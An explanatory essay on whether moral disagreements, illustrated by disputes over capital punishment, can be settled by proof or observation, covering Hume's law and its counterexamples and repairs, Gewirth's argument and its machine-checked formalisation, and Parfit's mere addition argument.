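# Can moral disagreements be settled by proof or observation, and what counts as moral knowledge?

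## What is a moral disagreement, and what would settle it?

A moral disagreement is a disagreement over whether something is right or wrong, good or bad, just or unjust. The usual examples are disputes over capital punishment, euthanasia, abortion and eating meat. Philosophers have long drawn conclusions about the nature of morality from such disputes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) begins with the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus, who observed that what one person thinks is good, another thinks is bad, and inferred that nothing is good or bad by nature. Metaethics examines inferences of this kind. It is the study of what moral judgements are, whether they can be true, and how anyone could know them. A moral judgement here is any verdict that something is right, wrong, good, bad, just or unjust, whatever kind of mental state it turns out to be.

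Whether Sextus was entitled to his conclusion depends on what moral disagreements are about and what would settle them. Capital punishment is a useful example because people who argue about it are often having two disputes at once.

### One dispute over capital punishment

Ruth thinks that the death penalty deters murder, and Sam thinks that it does not. They disagree about a descriptive claim, a claim about how things are. Specifically, they disagree about whether the threat of execution prevents murders that the threat of a long prison sentence, or life without parole, would not have prevented.

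Social scientists have spent most of a century studying whether the death penalty deters murder. The sociologist Thorsten Sellin compared homicide rates in neighbouring American states from 1920 to 1963. His results led to doubts that there was any deterrent effect, according to Donohue and Wolfers in *Uses and Abuses of Empirical Evidence in the Death Penalty Debate*. Later statistical work suggested that there was one. In *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?*, the law professors Sunstein and Vermeule (2006) cite a leading national study which estimated that each execution prevented some eighteen murders. Donohue and Wolfers then reanalysed the data behind the best-known of the new studies and found no clear deterrent effect in any of them, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Does the Death Penalty Deter?*

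In *Deterrence and the Death Penalty* (2012), a committee of the U.S. National Research Council reviewed the previous 35 years of research and concluded that the studies were "not informative" about whether capital punishment raises homicide rates, lowers them or has no effect. None of the studies took account of how severe the alternative punishments were. Researchers also didn't know how would-be murderers judge the risk of execution. That risk is hard to calculate even for a specialist, because states had executed only 15 percent of the people sentenced to death since 1976. So a question can be entirely factual and still be open. The committee did not think this one was hopeless, and it listed the data that would help answer it.

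Nora and Paul have a different dispute. Suppose they both accept the figure of eighteen murders deterred per execution. Paul concludes that the state may execute murderers, and perhaps must. Nora says that the state may not kill a prisoner to frighten other people, however well it works. They disagree about a normative claim, which is a claim about what ought to be done or what there is reason to do. Sunstein and Vermeule ask their opponents whether they would still favour abolition, as Nora does, if they were firmly persuaded that executions deter. Some would. *Is Capital Punishment Immoral Even If It Deters Murder?*, for example, grants the studies for the sake of argument and still rejects capital punishment in the United States, for reasons of justice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* describes the reverse case, in which people agree that executions have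 no general deterrent value but still disagree about them because one party thinks that death is the fitting punishment for certain crimes.

Many real disagreements over the death penalty are at bottom like Ruth and Sam's. If Sam opposes executions only because he thinks they are useless, good evidence of deterrence would give him reason to change his moral verdict as well as his factual one, but it would give Nora no reason to change her moral verdict.

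### Three senses of "settle"

Settling a dispute can mean showing that one side is right, getting the parties to agree, or deciding what will be done. People switch between these meanings, but a dispute like the one over the death penalty can be settled in one sense and not in another.

Suppose much better data establish that executions deter. Ruth was right, but Sam, who has campaigned on the point for years, refuses to look at the figures. The two still disagree, and their state's law hasn't changed. The philosopher Feldman allows for people like Sam in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*. By his definition, a disagreement can be rationally resolved if someone could offer arguments and evidence that ought to lead the parties to stop disagreeing. Whether they would actually stop is a question about their psychology.

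People can also come to agree without anyone having shown anything. Sam might give in because he is tired of arguing or fears for his job. Feldman remarks that some people concede points they shouldn't, even when they have heard only arguments. In *Rationally irresolvable disagreement*, Melchior (2023) counts a dispute as resolved only when the parties reach the same attitude by exchanging reasons or evidence, which excludes agreement that one side gets by coercing or drugging the other.

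A more respectable way to agree without an answer is for both parties to suspend judgement. Feldman's example is a quarrel over who won baseball's World Series in 1955. If two equally trustworthy encyclopedias give different winners, both parties should withhold belief until they learn more. They have then resolved their disagreement, though the question of who won is still open. After the committee's 2012 report, suspending judgement looks like the right course for Ruth and Sam too, at least on the evidence then available.

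Henderson (2020), in *Resolution of Deep Disagreement*, objects that this resolves little. Ruth and Sam would share only the proposition that executions either deter or do not, which neither of them ever denied. Henderson reserves the name "substantial resolution" for cases where the parties come to share the propositions that matter to the issue, and points out that people need this if they hope to act on their agreement. The objection seems right, but it counts against calling the result a success, not against the advice to suspend judgement. People seldom take that advice in moral disputes. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral epistemology* (2012) lists as one of the subject's puzzles that people rarely become uncertain in response to moral disagreement, though they do on other questions.

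Deciding what will be done is a further, separate matter. Donohue and Wolfers note that executions in the United States had almost stopped by the late 1960s. In 1972 the Supreme Court turned that pause into a legal bar when it ruled in *Furman v. Georgia* that the existing death penalty statutes were unconstitutional. In 1976, in *Gregg v. Georgia*, it allowed executions to resume. The rulings settled what the states could do, but neither ended the public argument, and hardly anyone would infer that executions became wrong in 1972 and stopped being wrong four years later. *Ethical theory and the problem of closure* (1987) draws the same distinction between ending a controversy by finally resolving it and ending it without reaching resolution or truth. Institutions need the second kind of ending because a state must either execute people or not, even while Ruth, Sam, Nora and Paul are still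 arguing. And even if all four came to agree, the legislature might not do as they wished.

### Proof and observation

Proof and observation are the two standard ways of showing that one side is right. Here, a proof is a valid argument from premises that the parties accept. An argument is valid when it is impossible for all its premises to be true and its conclusion false. A valid argument can still have false premises. Logicians call an argument sound when it is valid and all its premises are true, and Maitzen (1998) uses the word this way in *Closing the 'Is-Ought' Gap*. A sound argument will not persuade anyone who doubts a premise, so the definition of proof requires that the parties accept the premises.

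Paul might offer Nora the following argument:

1. A government ought to adopt whatever punishment for murder prevents the most killings of innocent people.
2. The death penalty prevents more killings of innocent people than any other punishment for murder.
3. Therefore, a government ought to adopt the death penalty for murder.

The argument is valid, so Nora cannot consistently accept both premises and reject the conclusion. But logic does not determine which of these three judgments she should change. She accepts the second premise and is surer that the conclusion is false than that the first premise is true, so she infers that the first premise is false. Her reasoning is as valid as Paul's. His proof has moved their dispute from the conclusion to the first premise.

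Paul can try to prove that premise in turn, using an argument from Sunstein and Vermeule. They argue that much opposition to the death penalty rests on the thought that the state carries out an execution but only lets happen a murder it failed to deter. They think this distinction between acts and omissions does not hold for governments, because a government is always choosing one policy or another. Nora can answer that a state kills on purpose when it executes a prisoner but not when its laws deter too few murderers. The dispute has shifted again, to whether that difference of purpose matters.

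Nora and Paul now know far better where they disagree, and one of them may find, on reaching the underlying premise, that he or she never had much reason to believe it. But the proof will settle the dispute only if they can trace it back to premises they both accept. People who disagree about a sum can do this because they already accept the rules of arithmetic. Everyday arguments also depend on a shared background, as the philosopher Robert Fogelin stressed in work that Henderson discusses. When two people argue about the best way home from the shops, "I want to pick up the fish last" counts as a reason only because both of them prefer fresh fish to stinking fish. Fogelin thought that in some disputes, including those about abortion, the two sides share too little background for argument to work. Feldman disagrees because he thinks the parties can always suspend judgement. It is a further,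 partly empirical question whether any moral dispute is radical, meaning that it would persist even if both parties were fully informed and unbiased and had reasoned well.

Observation is finding out how things are by looking, measuring and recording. It can bear on Paul's second premise but isn't enough on its own, because nobody can observe the homicide rate a state would have had under a different law. The National Research Council committee pointed out that researchers make up for this with strong assumptions, for example that punishments vary between states as if assigned at random, and that different assumptions give different answers. Paul's first premise is harder to test by observation. Even an accurate count of murders can't by itself show whether preventing them is the only thing that counts.

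### What Nora and Paul might be disagreeing about

Ruth and Sam have beliefs that cannot both be true. The main positions in metaethics differ on whether the same is true of Nora and Paul.

Cognitivists hold that moral judgements are beliefs and can be true or false. On their view, Nora believes that executing murderers is wrong even if it deters, Paul believes that it is not, and their conflict has the same form as Ruth and Sam's. Non-cognitivists hold that moral judgements are at bottom attitudes, prescriptions or plans, rather than beliefs about facts. On this account, Nora opposes executions and Paul supports them, and they conflict like two people who want incompatible things, because no penal code can satisfy both. The main modern form of non-cognitivism is expressivism, which holds that a sentence such as "executions are wrong" gets its meaning from the attitude or plan it expresses.

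Cognitivists disagree about what, if anything, makes a moral judgement true. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or feels about them. If realists are right that this holds for claims about capital punishment, then Nora or Paul is mistaken, and would still be mistaken if everyone came to share the same opinion.

According to relativists, the truth of a moral claim depends on the standards of a person or group. Nora's verdict may then be true by her standards and Paul's true by his. G. E. Moore objected in 1912 that if each party is only reporting on his or her own standards, they are talking about different things and do not disagree at all, which is hard to believe of Nora and Paul. Relativists can reply that two people who share standards can still contradict each other about what those standards permit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy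 entry on moral disagreement explains that people who do not share standards may still clash in their attitudes, much as non-cognitivists suppose. Moore's objection therefore does not refute relativism outright, but relativists still need to explain what people like Nora and Paul are arguing about.

Error theorists agree with cognitivists that moral judgements are beliefs, but add that all positive ones are false, because nothing has the properties they ascribe. On this view, "executions are wrong" and "the state ought to execute murderers" are both false, so Nora and Paul are both mistaken, like two villagers who argue over which of their neighbours is a witch. J. L. Mackie, the view's best-known defender, argued in 1977 that the variation in moral codes between societies, periods and classes supports the claim that there are no moral facts.

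### What knowledge requires

Knowledge is, roughly, true belief that is justified and not right by luck. Because the belief must be true, Ruth does not know that executions deter if they do not, however careful her research. The justification requirement excludes guesses, because a person who picks the right answer by flipping a coin has a true belief but no good reason for it.

The condition about luck excludes a less obvious kind of case. A woman glances at the clock in her local station, which has always kept good time, and comes to believe that it is ten past eight. She is right, but the clock stopped at ten past eight the evening before. She has as good a reason for her belief as most people ever have for beliefs about the time, but she does not know the time, because she would have believed the same thing if she had walked in at nine. Edmund Gettier made cases like this famous in 1963,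 and they persuaded most philosophers that justified true belief is not quite enough for knowledge. One precise version of the missing condition is safety, which requires that the believer could not easily have formed a false belief by the same method.

A moral belief could fail to be knowledge in any of these ways. Nora's belief about executions might be false. It might be true but based only on her dislike of the people who disagree with her. Or she might have reasonably accepted it from a teacher with excellent judgement who, this time, confused two cases and reached the right answer by accident.

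Whether Nora can know that executions are wrong depends partly on which metaethical position is true. If error theory is true, nobody knows this, because it is false and nobody can know a falsehood. Non-cognitivists hold that one cannot "strictly speaking", in the words of the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, know a moral proposition as one knows an ordinary factual one, though many of them still try to explain how one moral attitude can be better justified than another. Relativists can allow that Nora has moral knowledge, but only about executions relative to certain standards. Realists can allow that she has knowledge in the full sense, but they must explain how she has access to a truth that nobody made.

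On all of these accounts, a person can know something without being able to convince someone who disagrees. Ruth could know from good evidence, and not by luck, that executions deter crime, yet never get Sam to admit it.

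## Can a moral conclusion be proved from facts?

Paul's argument for the death penalty failed to persuade Nora because she rejected its normative premise, that a government ought to adopt whatever punishment prevents the most killings of innocent people. She accepts the facts about deterrence, so he would do better if he could derive his conclusion from the facts alone. The Scottish philosopher David Hume cast doubt on arguments of this kind in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). Hume noticed that writers on morality begin with claims about what is or is not so, concerning God or human affairs, and then move without comment to claims about what ought or ought not to be. He wrote that the word "ought" expresses "some new relation or affirmation", so these writers needed to explain how it could follow from premises so different from it. That it could do so seemed to him "altogether inconceivable".

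Philosophers now use the name "Hume's law" for the thesis that purely descriptive premises never entail a normative conclusion. Under this law, facts about deterrence can still matter to the morality of executions, but they can settle it only when combined with a premise like Paul's. Two trivial exceptions don't undermine the law: inconsistent premises entail everything, and any premise entails a logical truth such as "either the state ought to execute murderers or it is not the case that it ought to".

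### Prior's tea-drinkers

The law sounds obvious, but in this simple form it is false. The New Zealand logician A. N. Prior showed this in 1960 with a pair of arguments, which Pigden (2025), in *Barriers to Entailment*, sets out as a dilemma. Here is the first argument:

1. Tea-drinking is common in England.
2. Therefore, either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

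This is valid, because "either A or B" is true whenever A is. The second argument uses the same either-or sentence as a premise:

1. Tea-drinking is not common in England.
2. Either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.
3. Therefore, all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

This is valid too, because if at least one of two claims is true and the first is false, the second must be true.

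If the either-or sentence is normative, the first argument derives a normative conclusion from a descriptive premise. If it is not, the second argument derives a plainly normative conclusion from descriptive premises alone. Either way, Hume's law has a counterexample. The second argument's false premise about England doesn't matter, because the law concerns whether the conclusion follows from the premises, not whether the premises are true.

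One way out is to call the either-or sentence mixed, neither descriptive nor normative. Humberstone, in *A Farewell to Fragility*, replies that Hume's point was meant to be that no moral conclusion can be deduced from non-moral premises, and a mixed sentence is still non-moral. The mixed category would also be too broad. It would include "Every citizen ought to vote", which amounts to saying of each person that either she is not a citizen or she ought to vote. Greg Restall and Gillian Russell proved a version of Hume's law in 2010 that left out mixed sentences. Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, objected that their version did not cover the sentence about voting, though hardly any sentence is more clearly moral.

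Another way to defend the law is to apply it only to simple conclusions, of the form "Lauren ought not to do this". Singer (2015), in *Mind the Is-Ought Gap*, gives a counterexample that Russell credits to Gideon Rosen. Let "to flurg" mean to do something that one ought not to do in front of children. Then "Lauren is in front of children" entails "Lauren ought not to flurg", which has that simple form.

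Still, no moralist would bother with Prior's arguments. As Singer points out, someone who already accepts that tea-drinking is common in England learns nothing from the first argument about how anyone ought to be treated. To use the second, someone who thinks that tea-drinking is not common in England needs another reason to believe the either-or sentence, presumably a moral one. Prior's own example of such a reason combines the principle that anyone who does what is not common in England ought to be shot with the fact that all New Zealanders drink tea. Hume seems to have been right about something, but it is hard to state it in a way that Prior's examples don't refute.

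### "Ought" implies "can"

In 1964 George Mavrodes found a counterexample that is harder to dismiss as a trick. Many moral philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can", meaning that a person ought to do something only if he is able to do it. A state cannot bring an innocent prisoner back to life after executing him, so it is not the case that it ought to. This argument has a descriptive premise and a conclusion that seems normative. People reason this way when they excuse themselves by saying there was nothing they could have done.

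Someone might reply that "it is not the case that the state ought to" only reports the absence of a duty and is not really normative. Russell, in *How to Prove Hume's Law*, doubts that this helps, because the same principle also leads to conclusions that contain no "not" and are normative if anything is. If something is bound to happen, it cannot fail to happen, so it is not the case that it ought not to happen, which means that it is permissible.

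### Searle's promise

Prior and Mavrodes found gaps in the wording of Hume's law. The American philosopher John Searle wanted to show that the thought behind it was mistaken. Searle (1964), in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, offers this derivation:

1. Jones said to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars."
2. Jones promised to pay Smith five dollars.
3. Jones placed himself under an obligation to pay.
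4. Jones is under an obligation to pay.
5. Jones ought to pay.

Searle gets from the first line to the second by adding two facts. The first is that, in English, anyone who says these words in the right circumstances makes a promise. The second is that the circumstances were right. Jones was speaking seriously, for instance, and was not acting in a play. The third line follows because promising is by definition placing oneself under an obligation. The last two steps hold "other things being equal", which Searle takes to mean that nobody has an actual reason to offer why Jones should not pay. If there is no such reason, nobody has to make a value judgement. If a critic insists that the phrase conceals a value judgement, Searle is willing to move the phrase into the conclusion, since "other things being equal, Jones ought to pay" is still an "ought".

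An obvious objection is that the derivation depends on the moral principle that people ought to keep their promises. Searle answers that this principle is a tautology, and that philosophers miss this because they confuse two questions. One is whether people ought to have an institution of promising at all, which is a real question asked from outside the institution. The other is whether, given the institution, one ought to keep one's promises, which is like asking whether triangles have three sides.

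The standard reply is that other institutions work in the same way. In *Hume On Is and Ought* (2016), Charles Pigden compares the promise to a challenge to a duel. Among gentlemen who duel, a challenge obliges a man to fight, and anyone who understands the institution knows this. But it follows only that the code of honour requires him to fight, which is a descriptive claim about the code, and not that he morally ought to. Likewise, Jones's words show that the rules of promising require him to pay. To conclude that he ought to pay, we need a bridge principle, a premise linking the fact to the duty, which here would be that people ought to do what the rules of promising require. This premise is so much more plausible than its counterpart about duels that it is easy to overlook, but it is just as normative.

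Searle foresaw something like this. An anthropologist, he says, could report that by local standards Jones ought to pay, without endorsing those standards. He replies that this would be a different argument and that his own, taken literally, is still valid. It may be valid from the second line on, if saying that Jones "promised" already means accepting that promises bind. But then the second line no longer follows from the words Jones uttered and how English speakers use them. *Facts, Promising and Obligation* (1975) likewise holds that a promise entails at least a prima facie obligation, one that stronger reasons can outweigh, but that purely factual grounds can't establish that someone has promised. Searle thinks such objections beg the question, since it is an objective fact that a man uttered certain words and that they mean what they do. But the words of a challenge, and their meaning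 among duellists, are objective facts too.

Even if Searle were right, his argument would not help Paul much. If a governor promised voters that he would sign every death warrant that reached his desk, then by Searle's reasoning he ought to sign them, other things being equal. Nora will say that other things are not equal, because executions are wrong. Searle accepts that when a promised act may be wrong, somebody has to make an evaluation.

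### Two repairs

Pigden had already published a repair of Hume's law in 1989. It starts from the old idea that the conclusion of a valid argument contains nothing that was not already in the premises. Prior's first argument seems to violate this, because the claim that all New Zealanders ought to be shot appears in its conclusion but not in its premise. But the argument would remain valid with any other claim in its place. "Tea-drinking is common in England" also entails that either tea-drinking is common there or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs. Pigden calls an expression vacuous in a conclusion when replacing it with any other expression of the same grammatical type leaves the argument valid. He proved that an expression missing from the premises of a valid argument can occur only vacuously in its conclusion. "Ought" is vacuous in the conclusion of Prior's first argument. It is not vacuous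 in the conclusion of the second, but there it also occurs in a premise.

The proof isn't specific to morality, since it equally shows that nobody can derive a substantive conclusion about hedgehogs from premises that don't mention them. It also makes an exception for logical words. From "it is raining" one can derive "it is not the case that it is not raining", although the premise doesn't contain "not" and replacing "not" with another word would make the inference invalid. Pigden must therefore deny that "ought" is a logical word and that deontic logic, the study of what follows from claims about obligation and permission, is logic. Russell thinks this restriction alone might put off many logicians.

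In 1997, Gerhard Schurz treated "ought" as a logical word and examined the words it governs. He proved that if "ought" occurs in the conclusion of a valid argument but not in its premises, one can replace everything it governs with anything at all and the argument remains valid. For example, the popularity of tea in England entails that either tea-drinking is common there or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. The argument is equally valid if "shot" is replaced with "pampered", so its conclusion gives no guidance on how to treat New Zealanders. However, Schurz's proof requires a list, drawn up in advance, of which words are normative. As Russell notes, defenders and critics of Hume's law often disagree about exactly which words belong on that list, "promise" being one example.

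### Russell's theorem

Russell does without the list and counts a sentence as normative if its truth can depend on moral standards. She makes this precise with possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. A model specifies a set of worlds, what is true at each, which one is actual, and which are ideal, meaning that everything there is as it ought to be. At least one world must be ideal. "It ought to be that q" is true in the model if q holds at every ideal world, and "it is permissible that q" is true if q holds at some ideal world. A plain factual sentence is true in the model if it holds at the actual world.

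Let p be "executions would deter murder" and let q be "no state executes anyone". Take two worlds, and consider two models that differ only in which world is ideal:

| | p | q | Ideal in the first model? | Ideal in the second model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 (actual) | true | false | no | yes |
| World 2 | true | true | yes | no |

In the first model, no state executes anyone in the ideal world, so Nora's verdict, "it ought to be that no state executes anyone", is true. In the second model, some state does execute people in the ideal world, so her verdict is false. The actual world is the same in both models, so p is true in both. Because p is true in the second model while Nora's verdict is false, p does not entail her verdict. Nor does p entail the opposite verdict, that some state ought to execute people, because that verdict is false in the first model. Adding further facts about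 the actual world, such as what executions cost or how often courts convict the innocent, would make no difference, because those facts are also the same in both models.

Russell calls a sentence normative if there is at least one model in which it is true and in which switching the ideal worlds would make it false. Otherwise it is descriptive. The same definitions apply to a set of premises taken together. Her theorem, which she calls limited because of its last clause, is then:

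Descriptive premises entail a normative conclusion only if, in every model where the premises are true, the conclusion is true no matter which worlds count as ideal.

To prove this, suppose the "unless" clause does not apply. Then there is a model in which the premises are true and some switch of ideal worlds makes the conclusion false. Because the premises are descriptive, they stay true after the switch. The resulting model has true premises and a false conclusion, so the premises do not entail the conclusion.

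Prior's first argument has the form "p, therefore either p or it ought to be that q". Its premise is descriptive, and its conclusion is normative by Russell's definition, because in a model where p is false and the "ought" claim is true, changing which worlds are ideal can make the either-or sentence false. Russell therefore accepts that a descriptive premise entails a normative conclusion here. But the argument falls under the "unless" clause, because wherever p is true, both p and the either-or sentence stay true whichever worlds are ideal.

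The premises of the second argument are "not p" and "either p or it ought to be that q". In any model where both are true, p is false, so the "ought" claim must be true. If we then change which worlds are ideal so that q fails at one of them, the either-or premise becomes false. The premises are therefore not purely descriptive, and the argument is no counterexample. Mavrodes's argument, like Prior's first, falls under the "unless" clause. Something impossible happens at no world in the model, so it happens at no ideal world, whichever worlds are ideal.

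Russell defends the clause, which might look like an excuse invented to save the law, by arguing that uncontroversial barriers need one too. Nobody can deduce "I live on a mountain" from impersonal facts about who lives where without knowing who they are, because the sentence is true of some speakers and false of others. But anyone can deduce it from "everyone lives on a mountain", because that premise makes it irrelevant who is speaking, just as the impossibility of an act makes it irrelevant which worlds are ideal.

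Even so, the clause covers every valid argument from descriptive premises to a normative conclusion, because the premises stay true under every switch of ideals and the conclusion follows from them each time. The theorem therefore shows that the conclusions of such arguments hold whatever one's ideals are, not that no such arguments exist. Nora and Paul agree about deterrence and differ in their ideals, so such an argument could never favour one of them over the other.

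### What follows from the gap

The gap between facts and moral verdicts is poor evidence for non-cognitivism, even though non-cognitivists have an attractive explanation for it, that moral verdicts do not state facts. Pigden points out that similar barriers surround claims that everyone regards as factual. The Cambridge spies Burgess and Maclean fled to Russia, but it doesn't follow that all the Cambridge spies did, and Blunt stayed in Britain. Nor do premises purely about the past entail that there will be a climate catastrophe. Prior's trick works on these barriers as well, with sentences like "either Moore was an Apostle or all the Cambridge spies were Apostles" (the Apostles were a Cambridge society), and Russell proves all of the barriers from one general theorem. Nobody takes these barriers as a reason to deny that claims about all the spies, or about the future, can be true. Pigden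 recounts in *Snare's Puzzle/Hume's Purpose* that Frank Snare, who read Hume as a non-cognitivist, could not see how the passage about "ought" was supposed to help Hume's case.

The gap is also compatible with a close connection between moral and natural facts. Many philosophers think that two situations cannot differ morally unless they differ in some other respect. Pigden argues, against those who think this threatens Hume's law, that such a connection is not a truth of logic, even if it is necessary. For the same reason, the law does not refute naturalists who identify goodness with some natural property.

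In *Model Theory, Hume's Dictum, and the Priority of Ethical Theory*, Woods and Maguire think this shows how little the formal results achieve. They observe that one could prove a similar barrier for sentences about a favourite octopus. The results bear on ethics in particular only if their definitions correctly separate moral claims from descriptive ones, and whether they do depends on which moral theory is true. Some philosophers hold that it is a conceptual truth that it is wrong to torture people merely because they have inconvenienced you. If they are right, no admissible moral standard permits such torture, so the claim that it is wrong has the same truth value under every standard and counts as descriptive. If Searle is right, changing the standard can't remove Jones's duty to pay while leaving his words the same, so the report of what he said counts as a moral claim. Woods and Maguire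 were criticising Singer's version of the law and the one that Restall and Russell proved in 2010, but Russell's later theorem seems open to the same objection because it also lets any world count as ideal.

They are right that the theorem can't show that moral standards vary freely, because its models assume that they do. They are also right that it leaves open whether descriptive evidence can support a moral claim without entailing it. But this matters less for proof than it may seem. If some moral claims are conceptual truths, Paul can use them as premises that Nora must accept. One good candidate is that torturing people for being inconvenient is wrong, but Paul and Nora don't disagree about that. Paul needs a premise that leads from deterrence to the death penalty, and the meanings of "ought" and "murder" don't seem to supply one. He must either find it among the moral claims Nora already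 accepts or argue, as the philosopher Alan Gewirth did for his own principle, that no rational agent can reject it.

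## Can a moral principle be proved by reason alone?

Paul needs a moral premise that Nora cannot reasonably refuse. Some philosophers have thought that reason alone could supply one. John Locke claimed in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690) that morality can be demonstrated, as mathematics can. One of his examples is that where there is no property there is no injustice, which he thought as certain as anything in Euclid. It is certain because Locke defines property as a right to something and injustice as the violation of such a right. But these definitions don't determine who has a right to what. Nora thinks a murderer keeps his right to life and Paul thinks he forfeits it, yet both can accept Locke's example.

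In 1785 Immanuel Kant tried to base duty on reason alone. His "categorical imperative" requires people to act only on policies that they could will everyone to follow. A man who borrows money on a false promise to repay it fails this test, because if everyone did the same, nobody would believe such promises. The test is less helpful with capital punishment. Paul can will, as Kant did, that every state execute murderers, and Nora can will that no state do so, because neither policy would defeat itself if every state adopted it.

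### Gewirth's argument

Alan Gewirth made the most detailed modern attempt in *Reason and Morality* (1978). He began with judgements that are not moral at all but that, he thought, everyone who acts must make. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* uses a burglar to illustrate how undemanding these judgements are. In outline, the burglar has to reason like this:

1. I act for a purpose.
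2. My purpose is good, in the sense that I think it worth achieving.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose whatever.
4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me.
5. So other people ought not to interfere with them. In other words, I have a right to them.
6. What gives me this right is simply that I am an agent with purposes.
7. So every agent has a right to freedom and well-being.

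Freedom here means controlling one's behaviour by one's own unforced choice. Well-being covers what people need to succeed in their actions generally, from life, health and food to education and income. The right in step 5 is only prudential, because the burglar claims it to protect his own interests. It becomes moral in step 7, because the householder is an agent too. If the burglar denied her the right, he would be saying both that being an agent is enough to have it and that it isn't. Gewirth concluded that everyone must respect the freedom and well-being of both themselves and the people their actions affect, a rule he called the Principle of Generic Consistency.

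Gewirth thought his argument respected Hume's law because he asked what people must accept from their own point of view as agents, and did not infer rights from the fact that they act. Strictly, then, his argument would prove that every rational agent must believe that all agents have these rights, not that they have them. Gewirth thought this made no practical difference, because nobody could have a better reason to follow a principle than that rejecting it would be inconsistent. It does matter for moral knowledge, since a belief that nobody can consistently give up might still be false.

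Most critics attack step 5. Alasdair MacIntyre objected in *After Virtue* (1981) that needing something does not give a person a right to it. A chess player who needs her queen to win will do all she can to protect it, but she doesn't think her opponent ought to leave it alone. Similarly, the burglar may need his freedom and fight to keep it without thinking the police are wrong to arrest him.

Deryck Beyleveld defended Gewirth at length in *The Dialectical Necessity of Morality* (1991). He replied that Gewirth's claim is that an agent who needs something for all her purposes must, from her own point of view, claim a right to it, not that needs create rights. If the burglar denies that others ought to leave him his freedom, he must accept that they may take it away, and so that he may be left without something he is committed to thinking he must have. The chess player isn't in this position,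 because she can lose her queen and still pursue other things, whereas an agent who loses all freedom and well-being can pursue nothing.

This reply shows that the burglar has the strongest possible reason to resist interference, but doesn't seem to show that he contradicts himself. "I must have my freedom" describes what his purposes require, while "Others may take it" describes what other people, who have their own purposes, are permitted to do. The two statements conflict only if his requirements limit what others may do, which the critics deny.

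### A computer-checked version

The dispute over step 5 is partly about whether Gewirth relied on an unstated premise. Proof assistants are useful here because these programs accept a proof only if every step follows from what the user has written down. In *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018) reconstructed the argument in a proof assistant called Isabelle/HOL, using Beyleveld's summary of the steps.

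They proved two theorems. In the weak form, each agent can truly say, from her own standpoint, "I have a right to my freedom and well-being." In the strong form, which they added in 2019, each agent can truly say that every agent has this right. To get there they had to add premises that Gewirth had not stated, and their file, *Theory GewirthArgument*, sets these out with comments:

- Being an agent is an essential property. As a result, anyone who counts as an agent from his own standpoint also counts as one from everybody else's.
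- If something is possible and is necessarily good for an agent, then it ought to be so. "Necessarily" here means almost by definition, as freedom and well-being are good for anyone who acts.
- Whatever ought to be so ought also to be possible. This is a relative of the principle that "ought" implies "can".

The proof then derives a right from this need as follows. Freedom and well-being are necessarily good for me, so I ought to have them. It therefore ought to be possible for me to have them. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller treat having them as possible exactly when nobody interferes, so it ought to be that nobody interferes. By their definition, this means I have a right to freedom and well-being.

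The proof is valid, but anyone who rejected Gewirth's step 5 will also reject the premise that whatever is necessarily good for an agent ought to be the case. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe this "ought" as instrumental, meaning it concerns what serves the agent's purposes. But the obligation derived in the formal proof no longer refers to anyone's purposes, which lets it become an obligation on other people. The premise also covers every individual from every standpoint, so a burglar who accepts it has already accepted that the householder ought to have whatever is necessarily good for her. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller maintain that the step from "I" to everyone is purely logical and presupposes no universal moral principle. That seems doubtful for the strong theorem, since the premise is itself universal and close to being moral.

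They also checked that their premises were consistent, since inconsistent premises would entail any theorem. A program called Nitpick searched for a model in which all the premises are true and found one with a single individual and two possible worlds. It needed two worlds because the premises require that an agent can have freedom and well-being and can also lack them. The model shows that the premises are consistent, but not that they are true or that a rational agent must accept them. Because it contains only one individual, it also leaves open whether the premises would remain consistent if we added several agents whose freedom conflicts.

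Nora and Paul disagree about a conflict of that kind. Suppose both accept Gewirth's principle. Nora can point out that a prisoner is an agent and that his well-being includes his life. Paul can answer that the principle also requires people to help others keep their freedom and well-being when they can do so without comparable loss to themselves, and that executions protect future victims. They would still need to decide whether the prisoner's right or the future victims' right comes first.

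### The mere addition argument

Proof is more successful when the aim is to show that certain moral principles cannot all be true. The best-known example comes from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Derek Parfit presented it in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose that a number can represent a person's welfare, or how good her life is for her, with 0 for a life that is neither good nor bad. The argument needs three assumptions:

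- **Mere addition:** If we add people whose lives are worth living and nobody else is affected, the result is at least as good as before.
- **Equality and total:** If two populations are the same size, and one has more welfare in total and shares it equally while the other doesn't, the equal one is better.
- **Transitivity:** If X is better than Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is better than Z.

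Suppose a population has 10 people at welfare 10. A second population has the same 10 people plus 10 more at welfare 4, perhaps on an island that the original 10 never hear of. By the mere addition principle, the second population is at least as good as the first. A third population has 20 people at welfare 8. It is better than the second because total welfare rises from 140 to 160 and everyone is equally well off. By transitivity, 20 people at welfare 8 are better than 10 people at welfare 10.

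The same reasoning applies to the 20 people. Adding 20 more at welfare 3 gives a total welfare of 220, while 40 people at welfare 6 have a total of 240. So having 40 people at 6 is better than having 20 at 8, and therefore better than having 10 at 10. The table continues for two more rounds.

| Starting population | People added | Average after the addition | Better, equal population |
|---|---|---|---|
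| 10 at 10 | 10 at 4 | 7 | 20 at 8 |
| 20 at 8 | 20 at 3 | 5.5 | 40 at 6 |
| 40 at 6 | 40 at 1 | 3.5 | 80 at 4 |
| 80 at 4 | 80 at 1 | 2.5 | 160 at 3 |

After enough rounds, we reach an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living, and it counts as better than the 10 excellent lives we started with. The same argument works if we start with ten billion people. Parfit called the result the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of very happy people, there is a better, much larger population whose lives are barely worth living.

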